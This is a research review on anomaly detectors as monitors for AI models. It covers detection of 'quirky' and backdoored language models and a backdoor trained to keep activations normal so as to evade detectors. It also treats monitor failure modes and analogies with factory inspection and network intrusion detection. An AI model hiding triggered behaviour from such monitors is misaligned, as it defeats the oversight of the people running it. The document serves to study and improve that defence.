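Mallen and colleagues gave their detector only Alice's easiest questions as a reference. They ran probes at every layer on each question and scored it by the Mahalanobis distance of the probe outputs from the reference average. They then tested whether Bob's hardest questions scored above Alice's hardest, and the detector reached an AUROC of 0.95. Both groups were harder than the reference questions, so the detector couldn't have separated them by difficulty alone.

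The detector could still succeed by detecting the name, because every normal prompt contained "Alice" and no faulty one did. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, April 2025) removed this shortcut by using 16 names for characters like Alice and 16 for characters like Bob, and testing the detectors on names absent from the reference questions. With a Mahalanobis detector on Mistral 7B, the AUROC then stayed the same or fell on every dataset except modular addition, and it often fell by a lot.

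Johnston and colleagues tried many features and scoring rules on two models. A Mahalanobis detector that used activations had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B, well above chance, but these averages combine very different results. The table gives the mean AUROC over all the detectors they tried.

| Dataset | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
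| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 (quirk not learned) | 0.890 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.524 (quirk not learned) |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 (quirk not learned) |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 (quirk not learned) |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

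Three of Llama's five low scores don't fairly test the detectors, because Llama never learned to answer differently for Bob, which left little to detect. In the science and population sets, the correct answer was almost always "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones, so even Alice's test questions looked unlike the reference set. The detectors failed most clearly on sentiment. Both models learned the quirk, but the detectors averaged close to 0.5, and the best reached only 0.760 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama.

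On modular addition, by contrast, Mistral hardly changed its answers for Bob, but the detectors still told the two contexts apart. Johnston and colleagues also found that the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral scored 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.790 on questions where their answers differ. The detector therefore seems to detect the unusual context rather than wrong answers, so a company using it to find false answers would spend much of its time investigating correct ones.

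A detector trained for a slightly different problem can do worse than one that doesn't target any specific misbehavior. Johnston and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, which seems close to what Bob does, but it averaged only 0.642 on Mistral.

Combining anomaly detectors may not help much. Across datasets and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's results had a correlation of 0.97 with those of another method that uses activations. The correlation was only 0.60 with a method that estimates how much parts of the network affect the answer, but simply joining the two sets of features did not improve results.

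The detectors did somewhat better when they could also use the unlabeled test questions. The best detector then averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. A company could do the same with logged traffic to find misbehavior after the fact. The gain might be smaller in practice, because Bob's questions were common in the test data and real misbehavior is rare.

### Detecting a backdoor without reading activations

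A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Researchers often test anomaly detectors on backdoors because they can plant one and know exactly when it is active.

Most detectors look for triggered inputs among the activations, so a backdoor with normal-looking activations can escape them. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, published a method in April 2026 that doesn't use activations. It tests whether the model handles a new input with the same machinery as inputs that the builder trusts:

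1. Generate many copies of the model, each with slightly different weights.
2. In every copy, measure the loss on each trusted example. Also measure the loss on the new input, treating the original model's answer as correct.
3. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and each trusted example's losses across the copies, and average these correlations. A low average signals an anomaly.

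If two inputs depend on the same weights, changing those weights should help both or harm both. In this invented example with four copies, each number is the change in loss from its average.

| Input | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Correlation with trusted example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted example | +2 | −1 | +1 | −2 | |
| Normal input | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0.95 |
| Triggered input | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0.00 |

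Keenan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. A backdoor that damaged the model's ordinary answers would show up in normal testing. A well-hidden backdoor must therefore rely mostly on weights that can change without affecting those answers, and changing these weights affects only the loss on inputs that contain the trigger.

The method was compared with detectors that read activations, using backdoors planted in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. TED uses topological features of the activations, and the VAE detector reconstructs the activations themselves.

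| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | TED | VAE | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger, 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Trigger that the model must infer from context | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Backdoor trained to keep activations looking normal | 0.660 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

On the inferred trigger, the Mahalanobis and VAE detectors performed close to chance, TED did better, and the new method was nearly perfect. The new method also scored at least 0.987 with the simple trigger on Llama 3.1 8B, so it isn't limited to one small model.

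Misbehavior in these tests may still be easier to detect than real misbehavior. The method scores the model's own answer, and in the main language-model tests every triggered answer was the same short hostile sentence, which is unusual in itself. A backdoor that inserted a subtle error into otherwise normal code would be a harder test. The AUROC figures also leave out cases where the model didn't behave as its training intended.

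The method takes more compute than reading activations, which usually requires a single pass through the model, because it needs repeated passes and gradient calculations to generate the copies. It also needs a trusted set of examples whose answers the model reached in a normal way, and a correct answer doesn't guarantee that. Performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the same trigger. To save compute, Keenan and colleagues suggest picking out candidates with a low-threshold activation detector and confirming them with their method. The activation detector would then have to catch the inferred trigger, and a Mahalanobis detector barely could.

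### Backdoors that use ordinary parts of the model

A hidden behavior may not need unusual mechanisms. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (February 2026), Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues studied three models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. During the original training, the models' developers had planted harmless triggers that make a model switch from English to French or German.

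Lasnier and colleagues looked for the attention heads that carry the effect of a trigger. Attention heads are small components that move information between words. They ran the model on a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output for the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the foreign-language continuation became. They then repeated the procedure without triggers, comparing texts that began in English with texts that began in another language. This gave the ten most important heads for each trigger and for each language.

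The two lists shared three to six of their ten heads, which gives a Jaccard index (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one) of 0.18 to 0.43. Chance would give an index below 0.01. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over the model's existing language components, and that detectors looking for out-of-distribution activations can miss them.

The conclusion about detectors goes further than the experiment, which didn't test any. Between four and seven of each trigger's top ten heads were not on the language list. English text and active German heads might also be an unusual combination, even if each head is behaving normally. Switching language is a common, harmless ability, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

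Their result does weaken the assumption that a hidden behavior will look unusual. For example, an agent that leaks a customer list by email uses the same ability it uses for its ordinary work. Lasnier and colleagues suggest monitoring the heads for known behaviors instead, which would require a list of those behaviors.

### One model per product, or one for all

Factories use anomaly detection to find scratches, cracks and missing parts, because defects are rare and too varied to collect examples of every kind. Until 2022, engineers usually trained a separate detector for each product. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) examined whether one detector could inspect all the products. Choosing between separate detectors and a single one resembles choosing between specialist and general monitors, except that each specialist detector in a factory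 is trained on one kind of normal product instead of one kind of defect.

Many of these detectors work by reconstruction. A network learns to reproduce the features of flawless products, and the difference between the original and the reproduction is the anomaly score. A cracked bottle should get a high score because the network has only learned to reproduce intact ones.

But a network can also reproduce flawless products by copying its input, which You and colleagues call the "identical shortcut". Take a single layer that turns the features x into xw + b. If w is the identity matrix and b is zero, the output equals x. The training error is then zero, but every cracked bottle also scores zero. When a network has to learn 15 products at once, copying is much easier than learning what each one looks like. In one of their tests, a network trained on the products together had a training error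 that kept falling, while its ability to find defects peaked and then dropped. Networks trained on one product each kept improving.

The paper's model, UniAD, makes copying harder in three ways. Each layer of its decoder starts from learned queries that reflect normal products, no image patch can draw on itself or its neighbors, and training adds random noise to the input. Without any of these changes, the AUROC was 0.695. Using the queries in every layer raised it to 0.950, and using all three changes raised it to 0.965. The table compares UniAD with earlier detectors on MVTec-AD, a standard set of 15 products and materials.

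| Detector | One model per product | One model for all 15 |
|---|---|---|
| DRAEM | 0.980 | 0.881 |
| CutPaste | 0.961 | 0.775 |
| PaDiM | 0.955 | 0.842 |
| PSVDD | 0.921 | 0.768 |
| MKD | 0.878 | 0.819 |
| US | 0.877 | 0.745 |
| UniAD | 0.966 | 0.965 |

Merging the products lowered the six older detectors' scores by 6 to 19 points and barely lowered UniAD's. The best set of separate models still scored higher than UniAD, at 0.980 to 0.965.

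Preventing copying leaves a second problem, which Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) call inter-class interference in *Toward Multi-class Anomaly Detection*. A network trained on several products also learns to reproduce features that lie between them, so it may reconstruct a defect that makes one product look a little like another. Giving UniAD the product's label raised its AUROC from 0.965 to between 0.976 and 0.979, depending on how the label was supplied. Jiang and colleagues' own model, MINT-AD, uses product labels only in training and learns to recognize finer subtypes, such as toothbrushes of different colors. It scored higher when trained on all the products together (0.986) than when trained on each separately (0.977).

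Separate models did slightly better in that 2024 comparison. The detector SimpleNet scored 0.994 with one model per product, which means it misranked about 6 pairs in 1,000, compared with 14 for MINT-AD. SimpleNet's score fell to 0.730 when a single model was trained on all 15 products. On VisA, a second inspection dataset, separate SimpleNet models scored 0.971 and MINT-AD scored 0.957.

Adding products made the merged models worse. When Jiang and colleagues trained them on three datasets together, with 30 categories in all, MINT-AD's score fell from 0.986 to 0.969 on MVTec-AD and from 0.957 to 0.924 on VisA. UniAD's score fell from 0.965 to 0.936 on MVTec-AD and from 0.920 to 0.906 on VisA.

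All of these scores come from testing one product at a time, which in effect allows a different threshold for each. When Guo and colleagues tested the products mixed together, UniAD fell from 0.971 to 0.914 in their version of the experiment, and a newer detector, ReContrast, fell from 0.985 to 0.907. The results fell because anomaly scores are on different scales for different products. Intricate products are harder to reproduce, so a flawless one can get a higher anomaly score than a plain product with a defect.

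Guo and colleagues' solution works without being told which product is in the image. A small network predicts from each image the average error u and the maximum error g expected from a flawless item of that kind. The system then converts each raw score s to (s − u) / (g − u). Suppose a flawless circuit board scores 0.5, with u = 0.3 and g = 0.5, and a scratched tile scores 0.4, with u = 0.1 and g = 0.2. The raw scores rank the board as more abnormal, but after conversion the board scores 1 and the tile scores 3, so the defective item ranks higher. The conversion raised ReContrast's score on mixed products to 0.986, slightly above its original score with the products tested separately.

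### A proof that one detector beats many

*Multi-Class Anomaly Detection* (Singh, Luo and Li, 2021) offers a proof that a single detector trained on all normal classes has a higher AUROC than a set of detectors trained on one class each. If the proof were right, it would settle much of the question for anomaly detectors.

The set in their proof has m detectors. Detector i gives the probability P_i that an item is a normal member of class i. The set calls an item anomalous only if every detector rejects it, so, apart from a constant, its anomaly score is the product

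(1 − P_1)(1 − P_2) … (1 − P_m)

For the merged detector, Singh and colleagues average the same m terms instead of multiplying them, because a product of many numbers below 1 shrinks quickly and an average does not. With enough classes, the product would make the set accept nearly everything, including defects, and be no better than chance.

The proof assumes that the merged detector's score is the average of the separate detectors' scores, but training one network on all the classes doesn't guarantee this. It also relies on the size of the scores, although AUROC depends only on their order.

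An example with two classes shows that the set can even win under the proof's own assumptions.

| Item | P_1 | P_2 | Product (set) | Average (merged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal item of class 1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Defective item | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The set correctly gives the defect the higher anomaly score, but the merged detector doesn't. The proof uses the same constant for every item, although the underlying theory requires calculating it separately for each one. With two classes, calculating it that way makes the two scores rank all items identically, so neither design can have a higher AUROC.

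The argument is right that fixed thresholds are a problem. If ten detectors each wrongly accept 2% of defects, and their errors are independent, the set accepts about 18%. With specialists for misbehavior, false alarms accumulate instead, because one alarm is enough to flag a case. In both situations, the builder can compensate by changing the thresholds.

Singh and colleagues' experiments are also less one-sided than the proof. They tested every pair of normal classes in CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. One method's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.73 as a single merged detector (leaving out one outlier) and from 0.42 to 0.69 as a set of detectors. The other method's ranged from 0.41 to 0.76 merged and from 0.41 to 0.75 as a set. Their best method overall, DeepMAD, is a set of detectors, each of which uses the other normal classes as examples of what to reject. With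 nine normal classes of clothing images, it averaged 0.76, compared with 0.70 and 0.65 for the two merged detectors.

### Moving an intrusion detector to another network

Network security has a closer equivalent to a list of misbehaviors in signature-based systems, which look for known attacks and can't detect new ones. Anomaly-based systems instead learn what normal traffic looks like. In *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Layeghy and Portmann (2022) tested how well detectors trained on one network work on others, using four traffic datasets with identical features. Four supervised classifiers learned from labeled attacks and harmless traffic, and three anomaly detectors learned from harmless traffic alone.

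On a new dataset, average F1 fell by 56 points for the supervised classifiers and by 28 points for the anomaly detectors. The averages below are calculated from the published results.

| Average F1 | Supervised classifiers | Anomaly detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 88.0 | 70.1 |
| New dataset | 31.8 | 41.8 |
| Loss | 56.3 | 28.3 |

Layeghy and Portmann conclude that the anomaly detectors generalize better. Their scores did fall less on new networks, but they started lower, and the two groups were tested on different data. The supervised classifiers ran on the original mix of traffic. The anomaly detectors did so poorly on two of the datasets that the researchers tested them on versions with equal numbers of attacks and harmless records. On such data, flagging every record as an attack gives an F1 of about 67, well above the 41.8 that the detectors averaged on new networks.

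The original mix also distorts the supervised scores. In one dataset, more than 99.6% of the records are attacks, so a system that flags everything would get an F1 of 99.8. Two of the classifiers got that same score when trained and tested on this dataset.

Among the anomaly detectors, Isolation Forest had the best average on familiar data but lost 50 points on new networks. Two versions of the one-class support vector machine started lower and lost about 17 points each. One supervised classifier transferred well in only one direction, scoring 94.8 when trained on one dataset and tested on a second, but 4.9 when the datasets were swapped. Its decisions depended almost entirely on one feature, the packets' maximum "time to live", a counter that limits how far a packet can travel.

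The problem remains in studies from 2026. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest, a standard supervised method, on each of two datasets. The two models were 95.1% and 99.8% accurate on data from their own dataset but 38.1% and 39.5% accurate on the other. Part of the drop may come from the test itself, because the datasets share only seven features and models tested across them could use no others. A simpler classifier reached 77.8% accuracy when transferred in one direction, but its other scores imply that it did so by flagging nearly every record.

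In an evaluation published in November, Campos found weak transfer even between closely related datasets, and that many near-perfect scores in earlier work were inflated. A single attack can produce thousands of similar records, so a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set. Campos instead held out whole attacks, or whole days where the data didn't identify separate attacks.

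That study also compared general and specialist classifiers. Classifiers that only separated attacks from harmless traffic often kept acceptable overall scores, while those that had to name the attack often missed the rarer types. Using a separate classifier for each attack worked better on particular threats but made the system more complex. All of these classifiers learned from labeled attacks. Campos also cites earlier work by Verkerken and colleagues, in which four anomaly detection methods did well on individual datasets but lost performance when moved between two related ones.

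### What carries over to AI monitors

An anomaly detector depends on its reference data as much as a supervised one depends on its labels, so it goes out of date when normal behavior changes. But a builder needs only harmless cases to update it. In Layeghy and Portmann's study, detectors fitted to harmless traffic from the network under test did much better than detectors brought from elsewhere. A company that gives its email agent a new tool could likewise refit the detector on a few weeks of new sessions, but it would have to check that those sessions were harmless.

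The factory results suggest keeping separate baselines where possible, or at least separate score scales. A company usually knows whether a transcript comes from its coding agent or its email assistant, so it could give the detector that information, much as Jiang and colleagues specified the product for UniAD. A general assistant would be harder to monitor because its normal work is far more varied than 30 products. An agent that only files invoices is more promising because the detector has less normal behavior to learn. These are inferences from experiments on images. The experiments on quirky models don't test them, because those experiments fit a new detector for each dataset.

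The identical shortcut carries over only to detectors that work by reconstruction, which a Mahalanobis detector does not. The VAE detector in Keenan and colleagues' tests does reconstruct activations, and it did badly on two of the three backdoors in the table above, but they don't report whether the shortcut was the cause.

Factory inspection is also easier in one respect, because scratches don't adapt to evade it as attackers can. Keenan and colleagues trained their third backdoor with a penalty on any visible difference between triggered and normal activations, and every older detector did worse on it than on the fully trained simple trigger. Network security also faces opponents who adapt, so its poor results are a better guide to AI monitoring than the high scores from factories.

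An anomaly detector can also help build a list of misbehaviors. Keenan and colleagues planted two backdoors in one language model and compared how the losses of different inputs varied together. Without any labels, the inputs that triggered each backdoor formed their own group, separate from normal inputs. A reviewer who read a few cases from each group could write a definition for a prompted monitor or start collecting examples for a specialist. Keenan and colleagues also note that if a company already has examples of misbehavior, the same method can treat similarity to them as a warning sign, in addition to unusualness.
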